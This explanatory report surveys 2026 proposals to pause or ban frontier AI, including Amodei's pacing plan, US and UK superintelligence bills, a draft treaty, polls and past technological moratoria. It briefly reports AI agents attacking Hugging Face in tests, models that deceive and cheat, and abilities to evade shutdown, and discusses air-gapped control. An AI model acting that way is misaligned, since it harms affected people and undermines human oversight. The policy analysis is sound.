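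The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The text includes all three chip bills, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the defence bill within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). An 18-month ban would last longer than the gap between several recent generations of models. But it would bind only sellers of advanced chips, and American developers could keep training as before.

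### One international laboratory

Some proposals would restrict where developers can build the most dangerous AI systems in order to control how they build them. The best known is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match humans at most tasks. Under this plan, a group of states would run the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The member states would fund it jointly, share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. Companies could still build narrower systems, such as software that reads X-rays.

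A laboratory of this kind could take precautions that competing companies find hard to take. It could keep its best models on a network with no internet connection, and have the member states vote before each stage of a training run. Staff from several countries could watch the tests. When a model was safe enough, the laboratory could let outsiders send it questions, or release a weaker version, while keeping the full weights on site. Because no competitor could legally overtake it, the laboratory could also take months to study a worrying result.

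The laboratory would achieve little without the ban. People often call such projects a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but many plans with that name would only add a large public developer to the existing private ones. The Centre for Future Generations (2025), a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European version that would cost more than €30 billion over three years. This project might do valuable safety research and give Europe a model of its own, but it would not stop OpenAI or DeepSeek from training their own models, and it could give them another competitor.

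CERN is also an imperfect model for a laboratory that must keep secrets, because it publishes its results and its particle collider is too large to steal. An AI laboratory's most valuable product would be a file that fits on a portable drive. The laboratory would have to admit scientists from rival countries while preventing them from taking a copy.

The plan's greatest practical difficulty is getting governments to agree to it, a question Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set aside. China and the US would each have to give up their frontier projects and trust that the other had done the same. They would need ways to monitor chips around the world, which are still under development.

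### Would one laboratory be safer?

Confining development to a single laboratory would reduce the number of places where something can go wrong. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 10%. A single laboratory would have to be about five times as accident-prone as a typical developer to match that risk.

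But the laboratory's risk might well be higher than a typical company's. With chips from many countries, it could train larger models than any single company, unless its rules limited the pace. Every intelligence service would target it. Its staff might also share a mistaken belief about safety, with no competitor to notice the error. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's errors as outsiders. An international laboratory would need equally independent critics, with enough access to form their own view and enough protection to disagree with its managers.

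The more serious objection is that the people who controlled the laboratory would control the world's most powerful technology. A faction that took it over, or one government that dominated its board, would face no rival with a comparable system. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) examined the more modest idea of merging the leading Western efforts and concluded that it would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure about security, since a single project could get better protection but would attract more determined spies.

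The design of the laboratory could reduce this danger. Its founders could require a large majority of member states to approve each new training run, or divide the weights and the keys to them between sites in different countries, so that no single government could run the model alone. They could also allow two or three monitored laboratories instead of one, which would preserve some competition and independent checking but bring back some of the pressure to hurry. Voting rules are hard to settle because the countries with the most chips will want the most votes. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a group of Western-aligned states set up in 1964, initially gave the US about 61% of the votes. The US share fell as other members invested more, but China is unlikely to join an AI laboratory on those terms.

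These limits would have had different effects on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. New York's order would not have affected them, because it pauses permits for new buildings and doesn't govern what happens in finished ones. The chip rule would not have applied either, because OpenAI is an American company. An international laboratory with an isolated network would have given the agents no route to Hugging Face, and staff from other countries might have questioned the June alert. Governments could get some of these benefits without a world monopoly by requiring every frontier developer to isolate its riskiest tests and admit outside inspectors.

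## What would a slowdown, pause or ban prohibit?

Proposals to slow, pause or ban AI development directly address how capable a developer's models may become, whereas rules on sites and chips limit how much computing power the developer can get. The proposals differ in what developers must stop doing and when they may start again.

In a slowdown, companies keep building better models but take longer over each improvement. A fixed pause ends on a set date, whether or not AI has become safer by then. A conditional pause ends when a specified event happens, such as a regulator publishing its rules, so it could last months or decades. A permanent ban has no end date, although a later legislature could repeal it. A pause that lasts until scientists agree on safety becomes a permanent ban in practice if they never agree.

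Each proposal must also name the activity it would stop, such as large training runs, research into more efficient training, the release of new models, or the use of AI to design better AI. A rule that stops only one of these would still allow the others.

### Two open letters

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Its signatories included Elon Musk. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly, according to the extract in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). No leading laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Four months after the letter, Musk announced an AI company, xAI, and within a year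 Google and Anthropic had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

The pause the letter called for would have been hard to enforce even with more support. It applied to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which could refer to compute, test scores or usefulness, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4. A developer couldn't have known for certain which training runs to stop.

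The institute published a shorter statement in October 2025. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, described as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These two conditions replaced the six-month limit, but nobody specified how to measure either. The target also moved from the next training run to a type of system that did not exist yet, so companies could endorse the aim without changing their plans for the following year.

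Developers carried on, but in the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The group wanted the option of slowing down later, because no company or country could easily do so alone while its competitors kept going.

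### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026). Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computer networks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time well.

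Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI progress had sped up since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's estimate, and much depends on how well defenders repair their systems in the meantime.

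Amodei's plan would let training continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The first step is to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that their compliance can be verified.

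On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed laws would be based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Under the speed limit, a developer that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Officials could also block a company's internal training or use of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable, whereas Amodei's June proposal let them act only at release.

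The waiting period interrupts the feedback loop without stopping the research. Suppose a company finishes a much better model every 120 days. A 60-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for half of each cycle, and a 14-day wait would do so for about 12%. Progress would slow by less than that, because the company's staff and its previous model would keep working. A company might also weaken the rule by making many small improvements, so that no model is "significantly" better than the last.

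Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment and is delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors apparently didn't expect these steps to cost it much.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier”, Part 2*). Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pre-training would gain only two or three days, because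 other research continues. These are median results from a model with very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. Even so, the delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, along with caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks that developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices, and considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to control superintelligence, and expects the work to take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and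 try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

### What other AI leaders agreed to

Among Amodei's competitors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most specific promise. He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access, according to the reply in Reece (2026), *Pacing the frontier*. He told staff that the company was considering slowing development. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed its Astra model that month to strengthen the safeguards.

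Musk, by contrast, wrote "Dario is right" and repeated earlier warnings about AI, but did not commit xAI to anything specific. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed with Amodei. An employee who signed the July statement had already counted Hassabis among the leaders who supported being able to slow down. Supporting that ability is weaker than promising to use it, and none of these executives endorsed a halt.

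Critics doubt that the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for others to slow down. Trent sees the plan as a moat, a barrier that protects a leading company from competitors. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it supports public rules and independent evaluators more than it supports leaving the pace to competition. Amodei's call for legislation partly addresses it, though a company can also gain by helping to write the law.

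On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits could help with Amodei's first step, but a company can later ignore a voluntary accord without breaking the law.

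The US government has resisted wider international control. At a UN Security Council debate in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The US maintained this position when the Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's essay. It has been more willing to deal directly with China, and that month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

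### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to combine a permanent ban with a conditional pause. They announced their plan on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, but Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

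*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would make it illegal to develop or deploy any AI system that meets either of two tests. The first covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

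The first test may already cover current models, depending on which humans a court compares them with. A frontier model can do a broad range of tasks better than most adults, including writing software, translating documents and answering chemistry questions. It does less well against the best expert in each field. Claude Mythos Preview found software flaws that human experts had missed, but leading agents did badly in Kapoor and colleagues' tests of open-ended research. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". Shengjia Zhao, an AI researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks frontier laboratories are "very close" to exceeding even the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

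On a plain reading, today's best models probably meet the first test. The word "match" means that a model only as good as a person would count. Fortune describes the bill as covering systems that exceed human ability, which would be a somewhat stricter test. The clause on easy modification makes the test easier to meet, since developers can often greatly improve a model by fine-tuning it or giving it tools.

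The sponsors probably don't intend to outlaw ChatGPT and Claude. Their bill also creates a system for reviewing advanced AI, which would have little to review if every frontier model were already illegal. A court might therefore read the definition more narrowly. But the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and a developer would not want to risk its products and its employees' freedom on a court choosing the narrower reading.

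Congress could narrow the first test by requiring a system to outperform leading experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. That would protect current products, but it might let companies come very close to superintelligence before the ban applied. The second test avoids comparisons with people, but officials can't safely check whether a system could disempower humanity. They would have to infer this from smaller abilities, such as evading shutdown or breaking into networks. "Undermining" a government is also much vaguer than overthrowing one, and could cover a model that is very good at writing political propaganda.

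The pause would apply to advanced AI that falls short of superintelligence. It would end when a new cabinet-level department was running and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The condition for ending the pause is easier to check than scientific consensus, but it has no deadline. If the Senate refused to confirm the department's head or Congress withheld its funding, the pause could continue for years without anyone deciding to extend it.

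The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to get around a shutdown command or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Removing a model's hacking skill might also weaken its general coding ability.

People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A national ban would not stop developers in other countries from building superintelligence, so the US would also have to seek international agreements and use measures such as export controls to prevent it.

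### The British bill

The campaign group ControlAI has published a British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, that tries to stop developers well before they reach superintelligence. The bill classes a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by neutralising, getting around or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This definition depends on power over the state rather than general intelligence, so a model without that power would be legal even if it outperformed every mathematician in the world.

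It is less clear whether a very good hacking model would be legal. Such a model might help an attacker get around the police, and a large enough attack could seriously damage national security. The list of authorities and verbs could mean that a system is banned if it can get around any one authority, which might include a near-term model. It could also mean that a system is banned only if it can overcome the state as a whole, and nothing available today comes close to that.

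The bill also restricts three kinds of "precursor", so that its limits apply before a system has proved to be superintelligent. The first is resources, which must include computing power. The home secretary could require major suppliers of AI computing power to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, as far as the supplier knows, for what purpose.

The second kind is skills that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The government would have to list four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with little meaningful direction from a person, so a tool that helps an expert at every step would not qualify.

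The third kind is accelerants, above all automated AI research. Intentionally working on it would be an offence if the AI acted with "material autonomy", meaning that it influenced the goals, designs or methods and no person had approved them before each material stage. The legality of using a system like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which sped up part of Gemini's training software, would depend on what counts as a material stage. Engineers could approve AlphaEvolve's task in advance, but the system then writes and tests many programs that nobody has seen. That work would be illegal if each new design is a material stage, but it might be legal if the whole project is one stage.

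It would be a crime to develop superintelligence, or help develop it, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Individuals could receive up to life in prison, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Courts would normally have to order the weights and other materials involved to be destroyed. Banned work on accelerants would carry the same penalties.

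### Would training a model in cybersecurity be a crime?

Suppose a company in London trains a model on realistic hacking exercises to test banks' defences without human help. The British bill treats work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, so the training would probably be a serious offence, even if no superintelligent system resulted. Intending to help banks or following a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

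Ordinary training in programming is a harder and more important case. The company might want only a better coding assistant but find that the model has also become better at breaking into networks. It probably would not have committed the intentional offence, because it did not design the training for that purpose. But ControlAI's text presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever someone's work has materially improved a precursor skill. Prosecutors would then have to show that the company ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

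An improvement is "material" if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the skill. Mythos Preview completed the AI Security Institute's simulated break-in in 3 of 10 attempts. If a new coding model completed it in 7 of 10, many experts would probably call the increase meaningful, though with so few attempts some of the difference could be luck. The developer would have had warning, because Anthropic has publicly described hacking skill as a result of general coding ability.

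A company could reduce its legal risk by following precautions that the government would have to set. These would include filtering training data, avoiding rewards for prohibited behaviour, and managing abilities likely to improve a precursor skill indirectly. Failing to follow them would itself be an offence, punishable by a fine, and could also be evidence of recklessness. Courts could credit extra precautions only if they were meant to prevent a dangerous system from being built, so secure sandboxes and monitoring meant to manage an existing one would do little to reduce the company's legal risk.

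The bill could therefore prohibit much of the work needed to build a better general-purpose model in Britain. Supporters can reasonably reply that this is its purpose. If several ordinary skills add up to a system that can overpower a government, a ban on only the finished system will come too late. But Parliament would then be deciding whether to stop most frontier development, a much larger step than the bill's title suggests. It could narrow the ban by prohibiting precursor skills only above a measured level, such as reliable success in attacking defended networks, instead of prohibiting every meaningful improvement.

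The bill also has some safeguards against overreach. The government would have to explain to Parliament why its precautions are adequate and no stricter than the risk requires, and would have to review that explanation at least every six months. Individuals could defend themselves by showing that they did not intend to take part in an offence, could not reasonably have known about it and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. But officials could order a company to stop using a system for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

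The bill could cover a London team that designs a model and trains it in an American data centre, because a substantial part of the work would take place in Britain. Work done wholly outside Britain, such as OpenAI's in California, would not be an offence, so the bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and help convene ministerial meetings twice a year. The British government has declined to back the bill, and bills without government support rarely become law. The text also needs correcting. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

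### A draft international agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that instead defines what is prohibited mainly by amounts of compute. A coalition led by the US and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely. MIRI expects the halt to last much longer than the year or two that Amodei has in mind. People could keep using current AI applications. Lifland names this draft as one of the deals that the US could try to negotiate during a pause.

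Countries that joined would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and let an international body oversee them. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. The body could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

These limits are far below the computing power used to train today's frontier models. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 36 times the maximum, and even the efficient DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the maximum. Fine-tuning a model on a thousand or so examples would remain free of oversight, so the hospital could still adapt a model to read X-rays. The small student model described earlier would fall just below the threshold for the ban, but its developer would have to report the training run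 and accept supervision.

Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in registered and monitored facilities. The threshold is this low because of the training limits. At the speed per chip assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could run minor experiments, but would have to combine many such clusters to secretly train a large model in a useful amount of time.

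Limits on compute would become less effective as training became more efficient, so the agreement would also restrict research. It would bar scientists from working on better ways to train frontier models, or on methods that would make violations harder to detect, such as splitting a training run across many small sites. This may be the most intrusive part of the plan. Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may begin as a few lines on a whiteboard, and the same mathematics can help with weather forecasting or medicine. It is hard to say whether governments could check compliance with either kind of limit.

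A treaty can be written so that enforcing it doesn't require proof that a particular model is superintelligent. One example is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The draft defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No current model is known to meet that definition, and inspectors could not test for it. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

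This rule is clearer than those in the American and British bills because a developer can calculate before training whether a run is legal. But the amount of compute used only roughly indicates how dangerous a system is. Lawmakers could instead base a prohibition on what a system can do, which is closer to what they fear but harder to measure than what developers use to build it. The British bill combines both approaches but leaves most of the measurements to later regulations.

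### What do voters want?

Polls show broad support for caution, but the answers depend on how pollsters describe the choice. In April 2023, YouGov told Americans that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and about 69% said they would support a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI development. The question mentioned prominent supporters but no opponents or drawbacks, and "some kinds" let respondents imagine whichever systems worried them most.

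In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The rules were chosen by 80% and speed by 9%. This is good evidence that people would accept some delay, but someone who wants stronger privacy rules could choose the first answer without wanting anyone to stop training models.

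In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released with its October 2025 statement, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines support for a permanent ban with support for a conditional pause. In Britain, a January 2025 YouGov survey for ControlAI found that 60% would support outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI and 87% would support requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

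Campaigners for limits commissioned the last two polls, which may have shaped the questions, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. All four polls predate the attack on Hugging Face and the bills of 2026. None of the pollsters asked people whether they would support life sentences, a halt to better coding assistants, or giving up the AI tools they already use if a court decided that those tools matched human performance.

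## Have other technologies been restrained?

Opponents of limits on AI often argue that nobody can stop a promising technology. If they are right, public support for a pause would matter little. Scientists and governments have tried to restrain several technologies. In biology, they have halted experiments for months, withheld funding for years and outlawed a whole class of weapons, with mixed results.

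### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different species, a technique they called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. A colleague worried that such genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work. By the summer of 1973, other researchers had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance.

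In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the risks. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, the request covered only the experiments that seemed most dangerous, which involved animal tumour viruses or could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. No law backed the moratorium and many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

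The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. They set a level of containment for each kind of experiment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress never passed a law, but NIH paid for most of this research and could withhold the money.

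Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The moratorium had done little harm, and Berg later thought that early caution had helped the field succeed. But the episode also shows that experts can be alarmed about a risk that turns out to be small.

The timing also helped, because hardly anyone was making money from the technique yet. Stanford University applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. A request to stop might have failed a few years later, when companies were competing to sell products.

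### Withholding money from virus research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to learn how they might evolve. In 2011, two such projects on H5N1 bird flu, which had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, raised fears of an accidental pandemic. In October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the White House paused federal funding for certain experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses.

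The pause lasted just over three years. It stopped 21 projects at first, but 10 of them later got funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it.

The government enforced the pause through grants, so it could not enforce it on privately funded work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done in the private sector. Officials and scientists also disagreed about what the pause covered. In one NIH-funded project, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put parts of other coronaviruses into a bat virus, and the resulting virus could infect human cells. Critics said the pause should have applied.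 Others replied that the original virus could already infect human cells, and NIH reportedly concluded that the project was not covered.

The government has since become much stricter. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt, and in July 2026 the United States Government (2026) published a policy that bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The ban covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or recreating an extinct one, if the work could seriously harm society. An independent board will review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to recognise and report banned work can lose federal funding in the life sciences for up to five years. The ban still does not cover private research, although institutions that take federal money must report any they do. The ban also excludes most purely computational work, such as designing a new virus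 with software.

The policy's wording has drawn criticism from both sides. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. In September, 40 projects that agencies had suspended in 2025 were still on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. A law against dangerous AI research could be just as hard to word.

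### Gene-edited babies

Changes to an embryo's DNA can be passed on to later generations. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems had been solved and there was broad agreement to go ahead. Their statement had no legal force, but many countries already had laws or policies against such pregnancies.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. A third child was born later. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) reports that the local ethics committee had not followed the rules. Most of the world learned of the experiment only around the time of the announcement. A court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000).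 China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. By 2020, 70 of 96 countries in one survey had policies against pregnancies from edited embryos, and none allowed them.

As far as is publicly known, nobody has repeated the experiment. But most families lose little from this restraint, because couples at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the US involve couples for whom screening could not work. Editing is also still unreliable, because it may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Restraint will be harder to maintain if the technique starts to work well, especially if parents want it for height or intelligence.

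The ban on gene-edited babies has not stopped investors from funding start-ups in the field. Preventive has raised nearly $30 million, some of it from OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026). Two other start-ups closed, one because it ran out of money and the other because its founders fell out. One of those founders has since launched Origin Genomics, which says it may be time to reconsider the ban, according to Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026).

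The ban on pregnancies from edited embryos is mostly a limit on use. Eleven countries in the survey, including China, Britain and the US, let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory as long as no pregnancy follows. Research therefore continues up to the forbidden step and makes that step easier. A ban on releasing powerful AI models, without limits on training them, would have the same weakness.

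### Weapons with and without inspectors

The US renounced biological weapons in 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them. Its draft included inspections and a ban on research, but the US and the Soviet Union removed both, as the arms-control scholar Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons.

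The Soviet Union joined the treaty but ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. The Federation of American Scientists describes a network of 20 to 30 laboratories and research institutions. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the main institutes, defected in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the organisation that ran them, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Both revealed much of what they knew. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in January 1992 and banned it, nearly 17 years after the treaty took effect. Russia now denies that it existed. Historians still don't know why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons or whom they meant to attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

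Some nuclear arms treaties have let each side check that the other was complying. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and watched each other do it. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. New START, which took effect in 2011, let each side conduct up to 18 inspections a year.

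Inspections made cheating harder to hide, but they couldn't keep governments in the treaties. The US left the 1987 treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The lack of inspections probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A long-range missile is larger than a bus and comes from one of a few factories, whereas a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Nuclear inspectors also missed Iraq's weapons programme until 1991, because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared. The missile treaties limited weapons that both sides already had and could count, but an agreement to halt AI development would have to stop people from building systems that don't yet exist.

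### Restraint that is easy to overlook

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected many more cases for *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the website Verfassungsblog. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today. The US, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the design stage.

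Maas warns that people underestimate how often restraint works. People tend to remember the weapons that states built and the treaties they broke, but pay little attention to weapons that were never built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even if its backers stopped because of the risks, a treaty or public pressure.

Maas's list also includes projects that ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or simple mistakes. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Such cases show that progress along a particular path isn't inevitable, but they are little evidence of whether governments can stop a technology on purpose. Nobody has a full count of attempts at restraint, so the list can't be used to calculate a success rate.

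### What helped, and whether AI has it

Five conditions seem to have made restraint easier. The table compares the cases with frontier AI in late 2026. The entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Few actors | Visible inputs | Agreement on danger | Weak profit motive | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Partly, through grants | Enough to pause | Yes, at first | Safer experiments |
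| Virus research | Among grant holders | Partly, through grants | No | Mostly | Disputed |
| Gene-edited babies | No, many clinics | No | Yes, for now | Weakening | Embryo screening |
| Biological weapons | Yes, states | No | Yes, in public | Yes | Other weapons |
| Nuclear missiles | Yes, two states | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Other weapons |
| Frontier AI | Yes, for now | For training, not for ideas | Partial | No | For many uses |

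Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first two conditions. Few companies train the leading models, and a big training run is easier to notice than a secret germ laboratory, though whether inspectors could reliably check one is a separate technical question. But other developers are only months behind, so if only the leaders halted, more companies would soon reach the frontier. Better training methods are also much harder to detect than chips.

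People who work on AI only partly agree about the danger. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow down, and Amodei wants companies to use them, but Kapoor and colleagues would rely mainly on resilience. The biologists of 1974 only needed to agree that they should find out how large the risk was before going on. AI companies might agree on that much for a short pause, but a halt of many years would need firmer agreement.

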